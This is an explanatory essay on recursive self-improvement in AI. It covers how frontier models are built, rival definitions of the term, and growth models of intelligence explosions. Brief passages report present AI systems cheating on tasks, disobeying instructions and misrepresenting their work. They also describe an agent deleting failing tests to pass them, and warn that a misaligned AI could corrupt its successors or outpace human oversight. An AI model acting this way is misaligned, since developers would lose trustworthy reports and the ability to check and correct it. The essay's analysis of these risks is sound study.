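# Recursive self-improvement as a worst case in the AI debate, and whether it depends on a closed frontier

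## How frontier models are built and where AI can do the work

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help make more capable AI systems, in repeated rounds. People who think AI could end in catastrophe often treat it as the worst case, because the rounds might come faster than anyone can check them and might leave one developer, or one AI system, far ahead of the rest. Are they right to treat it as the worst case? And does the process depend on a closed frontier, in which outsiders cannot get the most capable models or can use them only on their developers' terms?

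Both questions became pressing in 2026. In September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an account of how AI was speeding up the company's research. At the same time its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automated research and development (R&D) might compress years of AI progress into months or less. Their group includes Pachocki, Jack Clark of the rival company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Judging such claims requires some knowledge of how frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, are built.

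### Weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training sets these weights. If a half-trained language model is given the words "the capital of France is" and assigns too little probability to "Paris", the training program slightly adjusts many weights to make "Paris" more likely next time. Training uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) by Bengio and colleagues. By the end, the network has learned patterns that nobody wrote into it, and the weights form a very large file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, so it matters a lot whether a company guards the file or publishes it.

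This also limits what self-improvement can mean in practice. To make a model much more capable, developers change the data, the training method or the surrounding code and train again, rather than editing the model's numbers by hand. An AI system that works on its successor therefore does roughly the job of a human researcher and goes through the same steps.

### From an idea to a working product

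Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would get better at mathematics if its training data contained full worked solutions instead of bare answers. Most ideas in the field are about this size. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes progress as mostly incremental: developers make something bigger, find out what broke, fix it and repeat. Ideas as big as the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, come years apart. AI systems can propose ideas of the ordinary size, and Chan and colleagues cite work in which they sometimes predicted better than human experts which ones would succeed. People still choose what to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results deserve more work, and Anthropic finds that its Claude models are still well behind people at choosing goals.

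The researcher then tests the idea on small models. One learns from worked solutions and another from bare answers, with everything else equal, and the researcher compares their scores. AI systems are strongest at this step. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It is less certain how well the results apply to larger models. Developers extrapolate from small runs to large ones, and Chan and colleagues point out that this already works from very small scales in some cases, but that in others a small test may reveal little about what happens at the frontier.

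An idea that survives needs a lot of data. Teams gather text, images and code, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form the model can learn from. Labelling examples by hand takes a lot of work, and developers increasingly replace some of it with synthetic data, which algorithms generate. In the invented case, an existing model could write the worked solutions and a checking program could discard those with a wrong final answer. AI systems thus already supply some of the data their successors learn from. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a check takes seconds. In biology, as Chan and colleagues note, feedback may have to come from the physical world, where it is slower, noisier and more expensive.

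During pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to train a network on the data. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that hasn't yet been trained to behave in a particular way. A fault can waste a great deal of machine time, so someone has to watch the run. AI agents, which are models with tools and some freedom to pursue a goal over many steps, now do part of the monitoring and much of the troubleshooting. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. Agents can help keep a run going, but they can't shorten it unless they find a method that needs less training.

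Post-training makes the base model useful for particular tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, and a reward signal strengthens the behavior that led to good ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent gain in capability to post-training and to letting models work through longer chains of reasoning before they answer. With automatic checks, people don't have to judge each attempt. They still decide what to reward, and if they choose badly, the model becomes very good at something they didn't want.

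Developers alternate post-training with testing, in which they measure what the model can do and look for unwanted behaviour. AI systems can do much of this work. At Anthropic, for example, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before anyone merges them. But an AI reviewer is a weak safeguard if it has the same faults as the system it checks. Chan and colleagues consider using AI systems reliably for oversight an unsolved problem, and they report that present systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work. Anthropic still counts deciding which results to trust among human strengths.

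The last stage is deployment, when developers surround the model with other software, such as a chat window, filters for harmful content and access to the web, and put the whole system to use. Deployment can also be internal, meaning that a company uses the model inside its own organisation. This is the kind that matters for self-improvement, because a new model can start work on its successor before any outsider has seen it. OpenAI says that people there decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

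In practice, the work does not divide neatly into these stages. The research group Epoch AI tried to list every task in AI research and arrived at more than sixty. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts them by kind of work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It does not sort them by training stage, partly because a task like writing experiment code would appear in several stages. OpenAI then applied this scheme to its researchers' use of coding agents. Between January and August 2026, use grew in every category, notably in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

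So agents do much of the building and running but make very few of the decisions, though their share of the work is harder to quantify. Being skilled at many tasks also doesn't make an agent equivalent to an employee. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to the summary in its *Our latest work*.

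### What the chips are for

Compute means computing hardware and its running time. Developers use it for training, such as the months-long pre-training run, and for experiments, such as comparing two small models to see which data works better. They also use it for inference, which means running finished models, for example to answer a customer who wants help planning a trip.

Anthropic, at least, spends more on compute for R&D than for inference. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

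Within the R&D budget, the final training run, the one that produces a model with a name, takes less than one might expect. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 12% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% for another Chinese company, MiniMax. The two Chinese companies had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu worked out what the final runs cost from the number of calculations each one took:

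cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak calculations per second × fraction of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10²⁵ calculations takes about 11 million chip-hours on chips that peak at about 10¹⁵ calculations per second and average a quarter of that. At $2 an hour, it costs about $22 million. The shares measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of the actual calculations is probably higher. Three companies is also a small sample, but at all three, most research compute spending went to work other than the final runs, including experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. Automated researchers would draw on that part of the budget, and a rival who already knows which ideas work could skip much of it.

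Compute also moves easily between uses. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI found that over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but extra work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method reaches the same test scores with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone doubles it roughly every four and a half months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $16 million a year later. Developers can keep the savings or spend the same $100 million on a more capable model. Other improvements reduce the compute needed to run a model of a given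 ability, so the same chips can run more copies. If those copies do research, the developer in effect has a larger research staff.

### Alignment

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail, it has met the literal request but defeated its purpose. This is a failure of alignment, and a more capable agent might hide it better.

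Developers work on alignment mainly in post-training and look for failures in testing, and AI systems now take part in both. An agent that cheats while working on a customer's program damages only that program, but one that cheats while preparing training data or grading a new model may cause a fault in the next model, and developers may see no sign of it.

### Software and hardware

AI systems can speed up AI progress through advances in hardware and software. Hardware advances bring better chips or more of them, for example by filling a new data centre with existing chips. Software advances, such as the worked-solutions idea, improve everything that runs on the chips: training methods, data, code, and the way a laboratory organises its research.

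Improvements to models, training methods and hardware differ most in how soon they can speed up further research. A company can use a better model in its own research almost as soon as the model exists, and a better training method can go into the next experiment the same day. Better hardware typically has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. AI already helps design chips, but a design that it improves overnight still has to wait its turn to be manufactured. Anthropic also acknowledges that the pace of chip fabrication or electricity grid growth may be the real limit on progress.

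This is the main reason Chan and colleagues, like much of the literature, concentrate on software. They add that AI systems are improving quickly at software work, which happens almost entirely on computers and has many clear measures of success. The companies that want to automate this work also know it better than any other kind, because they do it themselves.

The software route has its own delays, because testing ideas requires chips and a large training run can take three months or more. Whether progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware is therefore an open question, and much of the dispute about an intelligence explosion depends on the answer. The software route is also much harder to see from outside than new factories and power lines, because a company could automate a large part of its research on chips it already has, with models it has not released.

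## What counts as recursive self-improvement

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" so broadly that its earliest example dates from 2016. Anthropic uses a narrower definition and said in June 2026 that recursive self-improvement had not happened yet. They hardly disagree about the facts, but they mean different things by the term, and the confusion goes back to two older ideas about how a machine might improve machines.

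### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked alongside Alan Turing. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records that Turing had already predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Good (1959) added a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, arguing that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". He wrote that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

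The better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), came six years later. It begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, although people now associate the argument with doom. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how later ones would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge,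 a mathematician and novelist, quoted this proviso when he took up the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but shorter quotations leave it out.

Most of Good's argument is hard to fault. A machine that is better than any person at everything intellectual is better at designing machines, and it can presumably design one better than itself. But an explosion does not "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine designs a second that is 10% better, the second designs a third that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion also requires the gains to hold up, or the rounds to get shorter, as the easy improvements run out. That may happen, but it depends on how hard machine design is and does not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

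Others have noticed the gap. *Self-Improving AI* (Hall, 2007) makes a related point about a weaker machine. If people can eventually build an AI that is their equal, that AI can eventually build its own equal too, but neither has to be able to improve itself without limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives Good's sentence as an example of treating automated research as sufficient for an explosion. In the paper's models, the explosion may not happen because ideas become harder to find, or because the process runs short of something that more intelligence does not supply.

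### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known people to warn that AI could kill everyone, claimed to have invented the term "seed AI". In a mailing-list post titled *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) made this claim and defined the term as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a long design document for such a system. An infant seed AI might only mutate bits of its code blindly, but a mature one could run any machine instruction and change any byte of memory it could see. If a programmer replaced its fast sorting routine with a slow one, the mature AI would switch back as soon as it noticed. If the programmer deleted every record of the fast routine, the AI would eventually reinvent it.

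Unlike Good's machines, which design other machines, a seed AI modifies itself. This affects how fast one expects progress to be, because a program that edits its own code does not need a factory or months of training between versions. Yudkowsky considered an "ultrarapid takeoff" the most likely course and advised designers to plan for superintelligence arriving within weeks or hours.

It also assumes that one can improve an AI by editing it. Yudkowsky's *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) set out the first steps towards a seed AI. Its parts would first work separately, then together produce a single "choreographed" thought, every step of which the designers had worked out beforehand. By contrast, nobody worked out the weights of frontier models beforehand, and improving on these models takes research and a new round of training. The companies' work in 2026 therefore looks more like Good's picture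 than Yudkowsky's, but it is called "recursive self-improvement", a term that Yudkowsky popularised and quite possibly coined, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

### The definitions in use

The term has never had one agreed meaning. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys several kinds of self-improving software, and people have since used the term both more broadly and more narrowly.

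In its broadest sense, recursive self-improvement means any technology's contribution to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues remark that this usage could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Smiths, for example, used hammers to make better hammers. This definition is too broad to help anyone decide whether to worry about AI.

Ord restricts the term to AI but otherwise deliberately defines it broadly. It covers cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. The AI may improve its own files or build an entirely new system. Progress may explode, run a few times faster, or fizzle out. Ord's minor examples of AI partly automating its own development include its use in 2016 to find better methods for training neural networks and in 2022 to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices.

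In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for Anthropic, reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. A company where AI does nearly everything and people only choose the research directions does not yet meet this definition, and they treat it as a separate scenario of compounding efficiency gains. They don't keep to the definition throughout, though. Elsewhere in the piece they write of "full" recursive self-improvement, but "full" would be redundant under their definition.

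A second ambiguity in their version is whether an AI must actually build its successor or only be able to. An AI that could build its successor, but whose developer insists on human researchers at every stage, meets the definition on paper but is much less worrying in practice. Conversely, a reckless company might hand over all its research to systems that do it badly.

A company that announces recursive self-improvement may mean that its engineers use a coding assistant, or that it no longer needs engineers. It seems best to use the term in a broad sense, close to Ord's, and to add "full" when no human does any of the research. The broad sense lets us ask how far the process has gone while it is still under way, whereas the narrow sense applies only once the process is complete, which is late to start asking.

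### From a loop to an explosion

Even when people agree on what "recursive self-improvement" means, they often argue about different claims. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid the term and define several narrower ones.

The weakest claim is that there is a feedback loop, in which a system's output is later used as an input. AI and most other technologies have long had such loops. A loop does not by itself remove people from the work. Programmers have long used compilers, which turn written code into machine instructions, to build better compilers, and for decades the number of programmers grew as they did so.

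Full automation of research, in which AI systems do all of it, is a much stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the term "automatability", which they define as AI's ability to make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. They add that people might still keep their jobs because of regulation or because companies are slow to change.

Neither automating AI research nor being able to automate it is enough to make progress keep accelerating. If a company replaced a thousand researchers with AI systems that did the same work for the same money, the pace of progress would not change at first. It would rise if the AI researchers then became better, cheaper or more numerous, and it would keep rising only if these gains came fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Good did not address this condition. According to research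 cited by Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, has needed ever more research effort. AI research may differ because the systems it produces can themselves do research, but whether that difference is large enough is an empirical question.

If it does, the result is self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress keeps speeding up even though human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Acceleration alone is not an explosion. A technology that improves by 10% one year, 11% the next and 12% the year after is accelerating, but too slowly to cause alarm. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that acceleration may not last, because the strength of a feedback loop can change as progress continues, and a spurt may run into a bottleneck.

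Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it mathematically, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field literally expects this, and takes such a result in a growth model as a sign that the model will stop fitting reality before that date. Ord also shows that the mathematical definition excludes some very fast growth. A double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. The definition from Chan and colleagues is more useful for questions of human oversight, because it compares the speed of progress with the time people have to respond.

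On that definition, an explosion does not require self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose that automation makes research ten times faster and that the pace then stays constant. Progress that used to take two and a half years would take three months. Although the speed-up happened only once, a regulator would have much the same problem as if the acceleration had sustained itself. So a proof that acceleration must eventually fade would be less reassuring than it sounds, unless it also showed that the acceleration starts to fade early.

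Ord notes that many recent models of recursive self-improvement measure the efficiency of AI rather than its intelligence. They assume an AI that already does research as well as a person, and track how many copies of it a fixed stock of chips can run, so the workforce grows without any member becoming cleverer. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the workforce could also spend part of its time making its members cleverer.

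### Five hard cases

The definitions come apart when one applies them to particular systems.

| Case | Any technology that helps improve itself | Ord's inclusive use | Anthropic's narrow use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software runs on chips it helped design | Yes | Only if the software is AI | No |
| AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of the models it runs on | Yes | Yes | No |
| AutoResearch improves a small model's training code | Depends on what "itself" means | Yes, as a minor example | No |
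| An AI edits its own code | Yes | Yes | Only if the result is a new system that it developed unaided |
| An AI builds an unrelated successor unaided | Yes, if AI as a whole is the technology | Yes | Yes |

Chip designers have used software to lay out circuits for decades, and that software runs on chips from earlier rounds of design. This loop is useful, but research effort in semiconductors has risen alongside it, which makes it a good example of a loop that did not take off by itself. If the layout program is a neural network and the new chips are used to train later networks, the case falls under Ord's definition, though each round still has to wait for manufacturing.

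AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is closer to what people worry about. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Among other things, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. An AI system did therefore help to make its successors. But people chose the problem, wrote the test and ran the training, and a 1% saving on a ninety-day run is less than a day. For the improvements to compound, the time saved would have to make the next Gemini noticeably better at finding further savings, and so small a saving could hardly do that.

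Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released the AutoResearch script in March 2026. It gives a coding agent the training code for a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the model's score improved. It can repeat this all night without human involvement. This isn't recursive self-improvement, because the agent improves the small model, not itself. The process would become recursive only if someone used its discoveries to train the next generation of agents.

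An AI that edits its own code is the most literal case of self-improvement, but it may be among the least important. A coding agent can rewrite the tools and standing instructions around its model, and it may well work better afterwards. The model's weights stay the same, so the gains depend on how much the old setup limited the model. Editing code matters more when that code trains the next model.

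Suppose that an AI, without human help, designs a successor that works on entirely different principles and shares none of its weights or training data. Strictly speaking, this is not self-improvement, because the old AI is no better than before. But Good had this kind of machine in mind when he declined to guess what principles the later machines would use, and both Ord and Anthropic would count it as recursive self-improvement.

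### What the "self" is

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) asks what the "self" is, a question that this last case raises. When Claude helps to train the next Claude, the old weights stay the same, but the Claude family improves. So does the company, if the model, the chips, the unpublished methods and the staff count as a single system. In 2026, that system is probably the most accurate answer. This also affects who could run the loop, because a thief who copied the weights would get only one part of the system.

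Salvaggio is concerned with what lies inside the boundary. A loop without people needs some signal to replace their judgement. Automatic checks provide one in mathematics and programming, but progress there doesn't show that the models have improved at the parts of research that no program can check. Salvaggio argues that a closed loop with nothing to redirect it behaves like a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Adding agents may not help much, since they are copies with the same training and tend to converge on the same tasks.

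Salvaggio cites a summer 2026 experiment in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning approaches that had plainly failed. The experiment covered only two questions, so it is better evidence of how these agents fail than of how often they do.

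I think the microphone comparison goes too far for any loop that runs real experiments. A training run adds information the model did not have, because the score may or may not go up, regardless of what the agent expected. AutoResearch and AlphaEvolve both have this kind of signal, but they have no signal for whether the question was worth asking, and the objection is persuasive on that point. Cunningham and colleagues, who do not object to the idea of a loop, raise a similar possibility that AI might advance quickly at particular kinds of optimisation but not at others, and that the slow kinds would then hold up the rest.

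Most of the risk does not depend on whether an AI improves itself or builds a separate system. If an AI produces a far more capable system in a week and nobody has had time to check it, the danger is the same in both cases. The speed of progress, and the lead it gives one developer, depend on what the research produces.

Whether the improved system is the same AI or a new one matters more for what it inherits. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it, and Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in present models could compound as they build their successors. Both could happen even if the successor is a separate system, as long as the old system helps make it. Yudkowsky's seed AI would tend to preserve its goals, because it would judge every proposed change by the goals it already had. An AI that builds an unrelated successor has no such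 assurance that its goals will carry over. It faces an alignment problem of its own, and if it can't solve that problem, it has a reason not to build the successor.

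## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fizzles

Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Charles Jones devised the standard economic model of these opposing effects in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, and much of the recent work on self-improvement builds on it.

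### The model

The original version has human researchers and one equation:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much a fixed amount of compute can do, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers help. It is normally 1 or less, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 68% faster. β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

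Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is δ L^λ A^(−β). If the staff stays the same size and β is 0.5, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Jones argued that technology has kept growing anyway because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, grew too.

Now suppose that AI can do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the number of AI researchers the company can run, which depends on the compute it sets aside for them, C, and on how good its software is:

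L = C·A

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems do. They start from the roughly 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI can generate in a day. They divide this by 500,000, which is about how many tokens models produced in one test on research tasks that took them up to eight hours.

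Substituting C·A for L in the first equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, the growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and the acceleration sustains itself. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls and the process fizzles.

Most of the literature expresses this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, but Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values generally differ. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25. Below, r means the ratio.

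Ideas get harder to find as A grows, so each time A doubles, the workforce has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep the pace of progress constant. Under full automation, doubling A also doubles the workforce. If r is 1.5, the workforce only has to grow by 59% to keep pace, so doubling it speeds progress up. If r is two thirds, it would have to grow 2.8-fold, so doubling it isn't enough.

### A worked example

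With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 again, each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.25, or about 1.19, so the next doubling takes about 0.84 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about five, the third a little over four, and the fifth three. If the values are swapped, so that λ = 0.5 and β = 0.75, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last.

| Doubling | Total improvement | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5: time for this doubling (time since start) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75: time for this doubling (time since start) |
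|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2-fold | 6 months (6 months) | 6 months (6 months) |
| 5th | 32-fold | 3 months (22 months) | 12 months (44 months) |
| 10th | 1,000-fold | 5 weeks (31 months) | 2.4 years (12 years) |
| 20th | 1,000,000-fold | 1 week (36.5 months) | 13 years (82 years) |

The two cases would be hard to tell apart for the first year or so because measurements of AI progress are rough, but after three years they would be very different. Even in the slow case, software would improve 32-fold in under four years, which would still transform the industry.

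How fast progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which is harder to estimate than their ratio, r. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is also 1.5, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last instead of 84%.

### What the infinity means

In the accelerating case, the first doubling of A takes six months, and each later doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is therefore finite, at 6 / (1 − 0.84), or about 38 months.

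This will not happen, and it is fairly clear where the model stops being believable. The fifth doubling takes three months, about as long as a large training run takes now, and the fortieth takes five hours. No law of nature forbids very fast progress, but the equation leaves out training runs, the wait for experiments and any limit on how good software can get. It is a reasonable description until these things become important, just as exponential growth describes a colony of bacteria well until the dish is full.

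An infinity can also come from the choice of measure. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If a system stops making mistakes on some kind of task, this number goes to infinity, although its accuracy has only reached 100%. METR's widely quoted time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, could also go to infinity before AI matches people at everything.

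The effect of self-improvement depends on how many times A doubles before frictions set in. Three doublings would amount to a good year of progress for the industry, while fifteen would raise A more than 30,000-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the possibility of such growth seriously but describes the point at which the frictions set in as unknown.

### Estimates of r

The most quoted figures come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They counted the papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling, as a stand-in for research effort, and compared the counts with estimates of how fast software had improved in each field. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. But the uncertainty is large, and the 90% credible intervals for the other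 two fields begin at 0.73 and 0.38, well inside the range where progress fizzles.

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how fast progress would be after full automation. Averaged across fields, the estimates give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. They assumed the first doubling would take four and a half months, which is the current rate of improvement from software alone. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at today's rate would take about five weeks.

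The weak point is the λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, as if researchers never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic. They think the data are too thin to estimate the exponents separately, but hope the ratio is about right. However, the 17 months depend on the difference between the exponents. With the same r and a more ordinary λ of 0.75, the tenfold speed-up takes about 30 months. That is still alarmingly fast, so the conclusion holds, but the 17-month estimate is unreliable.

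The ratio has problems too. Some of the best ideas in language models came from computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves that work out. Compute also grew enormously over the same years, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have needed the extra chips. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains at high levels of compute and small ones at low levels. Crediting such progress to researchers alone biases r upwards. But most estimates leave out post-training improvements, which biases r downwards. They also measure how much compute it takes to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one.

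Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the industry's software became about three times as efficient each year. Giving compute two thirds of the weight, they estimate r at about 0.96, which is below the threshold, whereas another method in the same essay gave a value above it. The 0.96 estimate leaves out useful research outside the company, which probably grew more slowly, so the true figure may be higher.

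### Is the loop strong enough already?

These estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the work. In their model, this depends on the product of three numbers: r, the rise in research effort that comes from a more capable model, and the rise in capability that comes from more efficient software. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

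They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency raises the score by about four and a half points. They set r to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Research effort therefore has to double for every four and a half points gained, or rise by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

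Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and engineers there reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, and they add that a gain on people's tasks overstates the gain in research as a whole, because research also needs compute.

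However, the threshold is sensitive to the assumed value of r. If software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, as Chan and colleagues assume, it grows more than sixfold a year instead of threefold. The same formula then gives an r of about 1.7 and a threshold of about 9%, which matches the observed figure. But research inputs may also be growing much faster than threefold a year, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster input growth would lower r and raise the threshold again.

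The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful help to engineers to helping them a lot, so the latest models probably add more than that. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger. Given the inputs, their calculation is better evidence that the threshold is within reach than that it is far off.

### Compute

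Research takes chips as well as labour, because researchers have to test their ideas, and the arguments above account only for the labour. If there were a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, they might mostly be waiting to run experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the condition for an explosion depends on whether labour can substitute for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing chips, for instance by designing better experiments, and the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, research needs both labour and compute, and a fixed supply of chips caps useful research effort however large the workforce gets. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find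 as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, and if it were true, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

In between, at exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but compute accounts for part of the research input. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds. Only the remaining third would then grow with the AI workforce, so their estimates of r have to be divided by three, which brings them all below 1.

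To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed with prices. They measured compute in two ways and got incompatible answers. When they counted compute in the ordinary way, σ was 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute can easily replace each other. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

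Both answers come from the same facts. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if compute could replace researchers. But frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a single frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted spending from wages towards compute, so they probably can't do without these experiments.

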